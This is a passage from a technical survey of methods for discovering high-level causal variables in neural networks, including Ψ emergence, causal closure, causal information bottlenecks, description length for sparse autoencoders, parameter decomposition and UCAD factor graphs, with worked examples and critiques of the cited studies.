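| A neuron that is a fresh coin flip at each step | That neuron | 0 | 0 |
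| Neuron A copies neuron B's last value; B is a fresh coin flip | Neuron A | −1 | 1 |

Closure gives the sensible answer for the copied bit because redundancy does not affect closure. It also excludes the ambiguous merge of states 1 to 3, which had the highest effective information in the altered four-state system. With all four states equally likely, that merge has a closure gap of 0.04 bits because knowing whether the system is in state 3 improves the prediction. Merging only states 1 and 2 leaves no gap.

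But like Hoel's consistency filter, closure is not enough to determine a scale, because even a variable that never changes is closed. Pure noise is also closed, as the fourth row shows, because nothing in the system can predict it. A search therefore needs another criterion for choosing among closed variables.

### Merging pasts that predict the same future

Rosas and colleagues give such a reason using the ε-machine, a construction from computational mechanics, the theory of what an ideal predictor must remember. The ε-machine groups past sequences together if they lead to the same probabilities for future sequences. Each group is called a causal state. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, a 0 follows every 1 and a coin flip determines the bit after every 0. Only the last bit matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. A sequence of fair coin flips has just one causal state because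 its past doesn't help predict its future, so pure noise counts as trivial even though it is closed.

A macro-variable also has a second machine, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which merges histories of the micro-state if they predict the same future for the macro-variable. The υ-machine can therefore depend on details that the macro-variable's own history may omit. Rosas and colleagues call a macro-variable causally closed if its two machines are equivalent. The macro-variable's own past then contains every detail that makes a difference to its future. They proved that causal closure holds exactly when the informational condition does.

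Computational closure is a weaker property, which requires only that the macro-variable's causal states can be obtained by merging those of the micro-description. Building the ε-machine and then coarse-graining it gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order. If V is a function of the current micro-state, informational closure guarantees computational closure. The converse is false, as the last row of the table shows. Neuron A's values look like a series of coin flips, so its ε-machine has a single state, which results from merging all the micro-description's causal states. But A is not informationally closed, because its next value can be determined from B.

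The most useful of these results for an automatic search is that finding closed descriptions amounts to grouping the causal states so that all members of a group have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other groups. Mathematicians call such a grouping strongly lumpable, and algorithms for finding one already exist. But these algorithms require the causal states as input, and those are hard to estimate for a large network.

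### When observed closure fails under intervention

Despite its name, causal closure measured from a recording does not show what an intervention would do. Suppose that at every step two neurons, A and B, both take the value that A had one step earlier. After the first step they are always equal. Let V be the value of B. In any recording V predicts itself perfectly, so its closure gap is 0. But if A is 0 and someone applies do(V = 1) by overwriting B alone, V returns to 0 at the next step, whereas the macro-description predicts that it stays at 1.

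Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that causal closure shows what would happen under an intervention only if the system is fully observed, or equivalently if the observed probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. Otherwise it is a best guess from the available data. In a trained network, which researchers can observe completely, the main problem is that ordinary inputs produce only some of the possible states. In the example, A and B never differ in the recording. If an experimenter set the two neurons independently at random, the gap would be 1 bit and the error would be obvious.

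### Learning variables by maximising Ψ

Until 2023, anyone using Ψ had to propose the macro-variable first. *Learning Causally Emergent Representations* (Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas, 2023) trained a neural network to find one and recovered the known answer in synthetic data. *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2024) extended the method and tested it more widely.

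McSharry and colleagues train an encoder network that turns each micro-state into a value of V. Separate networks called critics, one for V and one for each micro-variable, estimate the mutual information terms in Ψ, and the encoder is trained to maximize the estimated Ψ. The encoder can inflate this estimate by expressing V in a form that the micro-variable critics fail to decode, which lowers their estimates without lowering the true mutual information. To counter this, McSharry and colleagues update the critics several times for each encoder update. After training, they freeze the encoder, train the critics again, and accept the variable only if the first-order corrected Ψ is positive. These steps make the estimate harder to inflate, but the critics' estimates are lower bounds, so weak micro-variable critics would still make Ψ look too high.

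Their main test used strings of random bits with two regularities. The parity of all bits except the last stayed the same from one step to the next 99% of the time, and so did the last bit. The true Ψ of the parity is 0.92 bits. The method found this value, and a decoder could read the parity from the learned variable but not the last bit. When the researchers removed the terms for individual bits and kept only the objective of predicting V's future, the encoder learned the last bit instead of the parity.

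McSharry and colleagues also trained an ordinary recurrent network to predict the next string. Its hidden state encoded the last bit and almost nothing about the parity, and its corrected Ψ was 0. They conclude that standard methods miss emergent features. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the recurrent network was trained to minimise the squared error on each bit. Knowing the parity of a string does not help to predict any single bit in it, so learning the parity would not have reduced that error.

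To find a second variable, the researchers penalised information shared with the first. The method unexpectedly produced the parity of the original parity and the last bit. They see this as a sign that the method can discover new aspects of a system. It also shows that combining two separate lasting bits can yield another high-scoring variable. The new variable's Ψ is about 0.86 bits, although the process that generated the data treats the two bits independently.

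The method learned a variable from recordings of a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally while cycling through four shapes. A decoder given this variable identified the glider's current shape 53% of the time, compared with 35% for a variable trained only to predict and 25% by chance. The decoder could not recover the glider's position.

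The method also found variables with positive corrected Ψ in three kinds of brain recording. The corrected Ψ was 1.2 for electrodes on a monkey's brain, 2.6 for magnetic recordings from people and 3.3 for brain scans of 100 people. McSharry and colleagues do not say what these variables represent.

The researchers checked all the learned variables by decoding or by recalculating Ψ, without interventions. This hardly matters for the bit strings, because the rules that generate the data guarantee that setting the parity has the expected effect on later parities. There is no such guarantee for the brain recordings. The researchers also did not apply the method to the neurons of a trained network, where they could have overwritten the learned variable and observed the effect.

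### Recurrent networks during training

Rajpal and Goodman calculated Ψ for a variable that emerges when a network learns a task. Their network has a reservoir of 500 recurrent neurons with fixed random connections. A trainable layer of 10 neurons, the bottleneck, takes weighted sums of the reservoir's activity, and a final layer uses these sums to predict the network's next input. The inputs come from systems with three changing quantities, such as the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic model of convection. Rajpal and Goodman randomly rotated each system into 10 dimensions. V is the bottleneck's activity along its three main directions of variation, and the 500 reservoir neurons are the micro-variables.

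In the July 2026 study, Rajpal and Goodman found that networks without a bottleneck learned the training data but failed on new rotations and new systems, while networks with one succeeded on both. During training, the prediction error fell steadily, but Ψ dropped and then rose above its starting value. Trained networks had lower errors when V predicted itself well and, for a given level of self-prediction, when individual neurons carried less information about V. Recordings from eight rats learning a maze showed a similar fall and rise in Ψ over eight sessions, using a bottleneck that the researchers trained on the rats' neural activity.

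The November study, *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), added controls. The researchers trained 20 groups of networks on true targets for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and further groups on false targets, which were either the correct values in shuffled order or values from another sequence. With the true targets, Ψ reached its minimum by about epoch 10 and had completed half of its later rise by about epoch 40. With both kinds of false target, Ψ fell in the same way but did not recover. By the end, the networks with true targets had gained about 115 nats (166 bits) more than the controls.

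The early fall therefore has nothing to do with learning the task, but the later rise does. This is good evidence that Ψ responds to what a network has learned. Ψ was negative throughout, even with a correction for redundancy between pairs of neurons, so the result is not evidence of emergence in the strict sense. Rajpal and Goodman expected negative values with 500 neurons and interpret only the changes in Ψ.

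The size of the change suggests that most of it comes from the terms for the 500 individual neurons, because three variables would need implausible precision to gain 115 nats of information about their own future. This would mean that training made V's future harder to predict from any single neuron. It may be more accurate to say that V became more spread out than that it became better at predicting itself.

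Rajpal and Goodman observed V without setting it, but their equations imply what would happen if someone set it most directly, by overwriting the bottleneck. The reservoir sends signals to the bottleneck but receives none back, so the overwrite would change the network's prediction at that time step and have no effect on V at the next one. V predicts its future only because the reservoir determines both its present and future values. An experimenter could instead set V by changing the reservoir, but many reservoir states give the same V, and nobody has tested whether they lead to the same next value.

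### Reinforcement learning agents

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied networks that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. They trained agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simplified version of Minecraft. For each task they used two learning algorithms, two network designs and ten random starts. They tested every agent at 21 points during training, for a total of 50,400 test episodes.

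They split the 64 neurons of a hidden layer into two groups, averaged the activity in each, and estimated how much the two averages together predicted about the future that neither predicted alone. They used this estimate instead of calculating Ψ. It avoids subtracting the same information 64 times, but it discards any synergy within each group.

The researchers tried to predict each agent's final reward from the first fifth of its training. Their emergence measure did this better than any single standard measure, such as entropy, in all six tasks. All the standard measures together predicted reward better than emergence alone in four tasks, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to the full set improved the predictions in three tasks and did not worsen them in the other three. Emergence is thus a useful summary of the network's activity, and on some tasks it contains predictive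 information that the standard measures lack.

A second analysis compared the direction in which emergence changed with the direction associated with higher reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 in five tasks and was −0.95 in the Minecraft-like one. Agreement was higher than for random projections but not significantly different from that for the standard measures.

Pigozzi and Levin say that these results cannot show whether emergence drives learning. They also did not look for a particular macro-variable. The score describes the hidden layer's activity as a whole, so the only candidate variables to set are the two averages.

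### Belief states in transformers

The closest thing to an ε-machine in a trained network comes from work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens predicts best by keeping a belief state, a list of the probabilities of the hidden states, and updating it after every token.

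In one simple process, the tokens repeat the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts with no information gives each of the three positions in the pattern a probability of 1/3. Seeing a 1 rules out the position that always gives 0. If the second token is also 1, it must be the random bit, because the fixed 1 always follows a 0, so the third token must be 0. If the second token is 0 instead, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as the first token was at the start. The two situations still differ, because the next two tokens could both be 0 at the start but not after the sequence 1, 0.

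All pasts that lead to the same belief state give the same predictions about the future, so one can merge them. The next belief state depends only on the present one and the next token. A belief state is therefore a macro-variable of the observer that can be updated without further details of the past.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these belief states in the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 activations at the end of the last layer, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training, and it remained good when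 they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Training rewarded the transformer only for predicting the next token, so it might have kept only the information needed for that. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a process that produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

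For this second process, the regression failed on the last layer and succeeded only when it used the activations of all layers together. Shai and colleagues expected that the last layer might lose distinctions that are not needed to predict the next token. But spreading the belief state across layers makes a causal test harder, because there is no single place where an experimenter could overwrite all of it.

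These results come from a probe. Shai and colleagues did not overwrite the belief state in these experiments to test whether the predictions changed to match. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) partly explain how a transformer computes the belief state. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it cannot update its belief one token at a time. They found evidence that it carries out a modified update that suits its architecture. Evidence of how the network computes the belief state makes it more plausible that the network uses it.

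A belief state can be as detailed as the process itself, so finding one in a network does not show that the network tends to form coarse descriptions. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions* (2025), a workshop paper, addresses this with a hidden Markov model whose amount of macro-structure can be adjusted. The representations in the residual stream changed systematically as the amount of macro-structure varied. The paper calls this preliminary evidence that macro-structure in the data leads networks to form abstractions, but its abstract mentions no interventions.

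Abdullah X (2026) built an intervention into the design of a similar benchmark, called Markovian Circuit Tracing. Small transformers learned six families of hidden Markov models, three networks per family, with an average loss only 0.0138 above that of an ideal predictor. The activations contained part of the belief state, and groups of similar activations recovered some of the coarse transitions between hidden states. Because the process is known exactly, the benchmark can also specify what a network should predict after an experimenter forces it into a chosen state. Comparing this with the network's actual prediction tests the macro-variable much as an interchange intervention does.

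## Compressing activations while keeping what matters

Ψ and closure suit systems that update over time, but most variables in a layered network have no next value to predict. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, suits such networks better because it scores a variable by how much information it carries about a separate target and how much other detail it keeps.

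### The information bottleneck

Let X be the detailed state, such as all the activations in a layer, and let Y be the target, such as the correct label. An encoder computes the macro-variable T from X, possibly with some randomness. The best encoder minimises the information bottleneck Lagrangian:

L = I(X; T) − β I(Y; T)

I(X; T) is the number of bits T keeps about the detailed state, so minimising it compresses the description. I(Y; T) is the number of bits T carries about the target. The constant β is the maximum number of bits of detail worth keeping for each bit about the target.

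Suppose X consists of two independent fair coin flips and Y equals the first. Keeping both flips gives L = 2 − β, keeping only the first gives 1 − β, and a constant T gives 0. The constant T is best when β is below 1, and keeping only the first flip is best when β is above 1. Keeping both is never best, because the second flip adds one bit to L and carries no information about Y.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applied this trade-off to whole language models. It measured how much information their representations contain about the input and about the predicted output, and concluded that pre-training leads to an optimal compression for predicting the text that follows. Across six families of open-weight models, those closer to optimal compression also tended to score better on six benchmarks. These results are evidence about training, but they don't identify any variable inside a model. The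 amount of compression also depends on how it is measured. If every input produces a different activation pattern, a layer keeps all the information about its input, and I(X; T) can fall only if the researcher adds noise or measures the activations coarsely.

One can also build the bottleneck into the network. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trained vision transformers with a bottleneck on what attention writes, which penalizes moving information between patches of an image. This makes the flow of information easier to follow, but a network trained without the bottleneck may work differently.

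### Information that a network holds but does not use

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and both equal the correct label on every input in the data. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network outputs h₁ and ignores h₂, so its answers are always right.

Each neuron carries 1 bit about the label. The Lagrangian is 1 − β for both T = h₁ and T = h₂, so the information bottleneck cannot distinguish them. No other statistic of the recorded activations could either, because the two neurons always have the same value. But of the two, only h₁ changes the output when overwritten.

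Probes have the same weakness, as the adding network with an unused copy of x + y showed. Such unused information may be left over from earlier processing, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such a case in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a linear probe could accurately read the count from the tokens for patches containing objects, but these tokens had no causal influence on the answer. The corresponding tokens in the middle layers did influence the answer, though the probe could read the count from them only weakly. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one where these tokens don't affect the answer.

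Models do sometimes use decodable information, though. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them both by how much a probe relied on each and by how strongly each affected the model's preference between "True" and "False". Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A search based on information can therefore find good candidates, but interventions are needed to tell which ones the model uses.

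### Replacing relevance with control

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, put the intervention into the objective itself:

L = I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T))

The new quantity, the causal information gain I_c, is the entropy of Y minus the average entropy of Y after T is set by intervention. I_c is zero if T correlates with Y but has no causal effect on it, however strong the correlation.

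The formula requires defining what it means to set T, since T is only a summary of X. Simoes and colleagues set T = t by choosing among the micro-states that the encoder maps to t. In practice, they give every micro-state the same prior weight and average the resulting effects on Y.

For the two neurons, let Y be the network's output. Setting h₁ fixes the output, so the gain is 1 bit. Setting h₂ leaves h₁ random, so the output's two values remain equally likely and the gain is 0. The causal Lagrangian is then 1 − β for h₁ and 1 for h₂, which makes h₁ the better variable for any positive β.

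This works only because the interventions include the states (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no input produces. If the experimenter allowed only (0, 0) and (1, 1), both neurons would gain 1 bit and tie again. Only the unnatural states show which neuron matters here, even though such states were a problem for effective information. Interchange interventions on a single neuron produce these states.

### Four mutations in mice

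Simoes and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated mouse gene that can have mutations at four positions, X₁ to X₄. The target is body mass:

Y = S + X₁ + X₂ + (2 − X₃) X₁X₂ + noise

Here S is 1 for a laboratory strain and 0 for a strain derived from wild mice. Mutation 1 or 2 alone adds one unit of mass. Together they add four units, or three if mutation 3 is also present. Mutation 3 therefore protects against part of their joint effect and otherwise does nothing. Mutation 4 never has any effect.

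An observer would still find that mutation 4 predicts low body mass. In the main version of the simulation, 30% of laboratory mice and 70% of wild-derived mice have the mutation, and the wild-derived mice are lighter regardless of it. Mice with mutation 4 are on average 0.41 units lighter than the others. Strain is a confounder, a common cause of both mutation 4 and body mass.

To remove the influence of strain, the method compares mice within each strain and then averages over the strains. This calculation, called backdoor adjustment, gives the effects of interventions from observations alone, as long as the data include the confounder.

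The 16 combinations of mutations have only four effects on mass: 0, 1, 3 or 4 units. When Simoes and colleagues allowed T four values and optimised only for control, the method recovered this grouping in 95% of runs. In a simpler system, where the sum of two bits influences the target and a confounder affects both one bit and the target, it succeeded in 98% of runs. In a third system, where the target depends on whether a number is odd and there is no confounding, it succeeded in every run.

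The ordinary information bottleneck also solved the odd-or-even problem, but it never found the right variable in the two confounded systems. For the mice, it gave the same value to every animal with mutations 1 and 2, so it missed the protective effect of mutation 3. It used a separate value for animals with only mutations 3 and 4. Apart from the effect of their strain, these animals have the same mass as those with no mutations, but 84% of them are wild-derived.

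All three are small, discrete systems whose causal rules the researchers wrote themselves. Simoes and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work, and their encoder needs a separate set of probabilities for every joint state. Fifty on-off neurons would have about 10¹⁵ joint states.

In a trained network, the input is a common cause of all the activations in a hidden layer, and this confounding is why h₂ correlates with the output. Backdoor adjustment for the input is impossible because a deterministic network produces only one activation pattern for each input, so the activations don't vary once the input is fixed. But researchers can overwrite the activations and measure the effects directly.

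### Merging states with the same effect

Eberhardt and Lee objected to effective information because an intervention is ambiguous if the merged states have different effects. The definition of setting T raises the same objection. Simoes and colleagues reply that T is an artificial summary, so they may define how an intervention on it works as long as they apply the definition consistently. Applying it consistently makes the objective well defined but doesn't make T causally valid.

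The problem disappears in one important case. Causal feature learning, which Chalupka and colleagues developed, merges two micro-states x and x′ exactly when

p(Y | do(X = x)) = p(Y | do(X = x′))

Every member of such a group has the same effect on the target, so the experimenter can use any of them. Simoes and colleagues proved that their method finds exactly these groups if it optimises only for control and T has as many values as there are groups. In the mouse example, these are the four groups of mutations.

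The causal bottleneck may merge states with different effects when it has fewer values or puts some weight on compression. Its descriptions can then be shorter than those from causal feature learning, but they may be ambiguous. Causal feature learning, by contrast, requires exact agreement, as Hoel's consistency filter does, so applying it to a trained network would need some tolerance.

Work outside neural networks gives some evidence that the variables found this way can be meaningful. *Encoding Causal Macrovariables* (2021) applied an ordinary bottleneck to climate data and found two variables that match the two known variations of El Niño, the recurring warming of the Pacific. Simoes and colleagues note that this approach is reliable only when there is no confounding.

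A related method, DeepCFL, uses autoencoders to learn a pair of macro-variables and the relation between them. *Learning Macro Variables with Auto-encoders* defines a macro-variable as something that is simpler than its micro-variable, shares mutual information with it, and relates to other macro-variables through simple mechanisms. The loss function that Swaroop, Elmoznino and Sridhar give in *Learning macro variables using Auto encoders* has two autoencoder terms that preserve information about the micro-variables, and a third that penalises errors when a simple function predicts one macro-variable from the other. That error is divided by the macro-variable's variance, so shrinking the variable towards a constant does not lower the penalty. DeepCFL performed well on synthetic tasks with known macro-variables, including one that recovers the identity of digits from pixels. But the loss does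 not involve interventions, so a shared cause could create the simple relation.

### The number of bits needed to send activations

A bottleneck needs a target. Description length doesn't, because it asks for the shortest message from which someone could rebuild the activations to a chosen accuracy. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the latents for each activation vector, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild it. The total cost is

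description length = bits for the latents + bits for the decoder

To choose an autoencoder, one trains several that meet the same limit on reconstruction error, rounds their latents as coarsely as the limit allows, and selects the one whose latents take the fewest bits to describe. If L₀ of the D latents in the dictionary are active, and each value takes B bits, the description takes at most about L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits. The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to identify.

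An existing autoencoder on GPT-2's eighth layer has 65 active latents out of 25,000. At 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. The autoencoder loses 7% of the variance, so this comparison favours it. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report that it needs 13,993 bits, which is the 7 bits for the value multiplied by the 1,999 bits for the index. Their own formula adds these numbers, which gives only 2,006 bits.

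The size of the decoder matters more than their calculation suggests. They leave it out because it stays fixed as the data grow, but a dictionary that memorises the data grows too. If the dictionary has one latent for each of a billion recorded activations, identifying an activation's latent takes only 30 bits, but storing the dictionary takes 5,376 bits per activation. Counting only the latents therefore makes memorising look extremely efficient, when it takes slightly more bits in total than sending the raw activations.

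Ayonrinde and colleagues ran their experiment on images of handwritten digits, not on the activations of a trained network. Among autoencoders with equal error, those with many active latents and small dictionaries learned small fragments of digits, while those with very few active latents and large dictionaries learned nearly complete digits. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description of the images was between these extremes and learned pen strokes that several digits share.

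They also show how minimizing description length can discourage feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder could give each its own latent, or use three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Using three latents always gives fewer active latents on average. But if A and B are independent, it needs 0.95 bits per input and using two needs 0.94, so description length favors the two general features. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-latent version needs only 0.69 bits and is favored instead.

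That decision depends entirely on how often A and B occur together. Even if a network uses them separately, the shortest description of its activations can merge them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that this problem is general. In the paper's simplified model, a latent in a small autoencoder can represent concept j alone or both j and i. With three concepts and two latents, both of which may be active, the mixed latent gives a smaller error whenever i is present in more than half of the cases where j is. An autoencoder that keeps its concepts separate must then use more active latents or accept a larger error.

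They used this result to check nine published measures of autoencoder quality on autoencoders trained on Gemma, a language model from Google. If a measure tracks the mixing of concepts, it should generally improve as the limits on error and active latents relax. None clearly did, and the score in which a language model judges explanations of the latents worsened in 89% of comparisons. Flaws in the measures may not fully explain this, because the theorem concerns the best possible autoencoder under each limit, and the trained ones may fall short of it by different amounts.

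### Short descriptions of a network's parameters

A short description of activations doesn't explain how the network computes with them, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide up the weights instead. They look for components that add up exactly to the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. In their example, if one component stores a single fact, such as that the sky is blue, removing that component should make no difference on inputs that don't involve the fact.

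Their method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input, then trained those components to reproduce the network's output without the others. It recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks, including one that stored more features than it had neurons and another that spread its computations over several layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same aims by randomly removing components during training.

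*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads a macro-variable, the value of the activations along one direction, and writes its result along another.

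A second network predicts which subcomponents matter at each position in a text. The training procedure then fully or partly removes the others and penalises any change in the output. It chooses some removals at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. This amounts to running an unmapped-variable test during training.

The search for damaging removals also blocks a trivial solution in which each input has its own component that reproduces the right output. This solution would look perfect if one always removed all the other components together, but removing only some of them would leave unrelated components active and spoil the output.

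VPD found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position. When Bushnaq and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the number of subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed. With transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation through sparse latents, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting.

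The decomposition is less convincing as a complete account of the model. Using only the subcomponents that VPD marked as important raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had already reached that level after about 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant parts are also not fully independent of the output:

| Steps spent searching for damaging removals | Divergence from the original output |
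|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring complete robustness, because a strong enough search can add up tiny, normally harmless interference from many unused parts. They expect that considerably more robustness is possible, but don't know how much is necessary.

Direct interventions show that some individual subcomponents have specific effects. In one attention layer, removing a particular subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any of the others had little effect. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited another subcomponent by hand and changed which emoticons the model predicted. These results do not yet amount to a causal abstraction of the model, and the researchers say they have not explained its full computational graph.

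The method favours parts that the network rarely needs, rather than directly minimising the length of an explanation. It does so partly because a part used often must be stored more precisely to keep the total error low. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this preference as a stand-in for computational simplicity, which still has no satisfactory general measure.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applied parameter decomposition to the much larger models Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. Leaving out VPD's removal and parameter losses made its parts easier to interpret on both models, but less suitable for editing the weights, since researchers could not change the parts independently as reliably. The paper's own methods also omit these losses, partly because including them would take considerable further work.

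## Learning the high-level model from activations alone

Ψ, the information bottleneck and parameter decomposition yield variables or components, but a high-level causal model must also specify how its variables influence one another. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) presents UCAD, a method that learns the variables and their influences together. It uses recordings of a network's neurons, including some made while an experimenter overwrites some of the neurons. Nobody has to propose a high-level model or name a target, but UCAD relies on a strong assumption about how the neurons influence each other.

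### A few factors between the neurons

Saulus and colleagues assume that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden variables, called factors. Each factor combines the values of some neurons (its parents) and influences others (its children). Lopez, Hütter and colleagues (2022) introduced this structure in *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* to study genes, which often act in groups that share the same causes and effects. Saulus and colleagues expect neurons to form similar groups, because networks spread their computations over many neurons.

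Suppose neurons a, b and c in one layer can influence d, e and f in the next. In this table, a 1 means that the row's neuron influences the column's neuron.

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors can produce this pattern. Z₁ has parents a and b and children d and e, while Z₂ has parents b and c and children e and f. The pattern has no 1 for a and f because neither factor has a as a parent and f as a child.

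In matrix form, the table A is a product of two smaller tables:

A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

Q records each factor's parents, and R records its children. Here the rows of Q are (1, 0) for a, (1, 1) for b and (0, 1) for c, and R has the same rows for d, e and f. The symbol ⋄ stands for Boolean multiplication, which works like ordinary matrix multiplication except that 1 + 1 = 1. For example, neuron b reaches e through both factors, but the table entry is still 1. A table's Boolean rank is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, which is 2 here.

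### Why the factors form a causal abstraction

To turn the table into a causal model, let Z₁ = a + b and Z₂ = b + c, and let the next layer compute d = 2Z₁, e = Z₁ + Z₂ and f = 3Z₂. A third factor, Z₃ = d + f, influences a later layer. Substituting the formulas for d and f removes the neurons and leaves the high-level model Z₃ = 2Z₁ + 3Z₂.

Overwriting d with 5 changes Z₃ to 5 + 3Z₂. The matching high-level intervention replaces the term 2Z₁ with 5 and gives the same result. More generally, Saulus and colleagues prove that the high-level model is an exact transformation of the network if neurons influence each other only through factors and the factors are noise-free functions of their parents. This holds for any way of fixing neurons' values and any distribution of inputs.

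These high-level interventions usually change part of a factor's formula instead of fixing the factor's value. An experimenter can change Z₁ alone by overwriting a, which has no other effects. Overwriting b would also change Z₂.

The factors also avoid the ambiguity in effective information, because merged states have the same downstream effects. In the example, the states (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) of a, b and c both give Z₁ = 3 and Z₂ = 3, so the later neurons respond identically. The factors are therefore causally valid if the network has the assumed structure, but it is uncertain whether a trained network does.

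An ordinary fully connected network has a low Boolean rank simply because every neuron in one layer influences every neuron in the next, so the table contains only 1s and one factor can reproduce it. But that factor would have to store the whole state of the layer, whereas each of UCAD's factors is a single number. For a trained network, the substantive assumption is that a few numbers carry nearly all the influence between neurons.

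### Anchors

Even a correct table of influences might have several factorisations. Saulus and colleagues rule this out with anchors, which are neurons tied to a single factor. An in-anchor is a parent of exactly one factor, and an out-anchor is a child of exactly one factor. In the example, a and c are in-anchors, and d and f are out-anchors.

The row for an in-anchor lists exactly its factor's children. One can find these rows without knowing the factors, because they are the rows that do not contain all the 1s of any non-zero row with fewer 1s. Row b contains all the 1s of row a, so b is not an in-anchor. Rows a and c give the two sets of children, {d, e} and {e, f}. Columns d and f likewise give the two sets of parents, {a, b} and {b, c}. Since a influences d, the parents {a, b} and the children {d, e} belong to the same factor.

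Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has at least one anchor of each kind, only one such factorisation exists, apart from the order of the factors.

Without anchors, the answer can be ambiguous. Suppose b no longer influences e:

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors can no longer reproduce the table, but three can, in at least two ways. One solution has a separate factor for each of a, b and c, with two children each, and no out-anchors. The other has a separate factor for each of d, e and f, with two parents each, and no in-anchors. Nothing in the table favors either solution.

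Lopez and colleagues proved that in large random factor graphs, adding or removing a single influence almost always raises the Boolean rank. They saw this as an advantage, since few of the graphs one might infer by mistake would then have a low rank. It is also a concern for trained networks, where most connections are weak rather than absent, so the number of factors may depend on which connections the researcher chooses to ignore.

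Requiring anchors is weaker than requiring constructive abstraction, which would not allow two variables to share b or e. Saulus and colleagues consider it plausible that some neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept, even if most contribute to several. They do not test this directly, and it is hard to take for granted because trained networks contain many polysemantic neurons.

### Values and their codes

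Anchors determine which neurons belong to each factor, but not how the factor encodes its value. Suppose we replace Z₁ with its cube and have d and e take the cube root before using it. Every neuron then behaves as before, under both observation and intervention. The same is true of any reversible re-coding of a factor.

There is less freedom to re-code each factor if the factors are linear functions of their parents, or if the children are linear functions of the factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that, given the out-anchors, a re-coding can then change only a factor's scale and zero point, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Even an arbitrary re-coding is more limited than the unrestricted maps that can fit every program to every network, because it acts on each factor separately.

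### The training objective

In practice, UCAD learns the table of influences and the formulas together by gradient descent. For every pair of a neuron and a factor, it chooses whether the neuron is a parent, a child or neither. The model computes each factor from its parents, then predicts each neuron from the factors that influence it, allowing for Gaussian noise. Training maximises

S = average of Σ log p(xⱼ | factors that influence neuron j)

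The average covers ordinary recordings and recordings made under interventions. The sum leaves out overwritten neurons, because the experimenter determined their values. The solution must also satisfy three constraints:

- Influences must not form a cycle. In a layered network, all of a factor's parents must be in earlier layers than all of its children.
- Every factor must have an in-anchor and an out-anchor.
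- The links between neurons and factors must be sparse.

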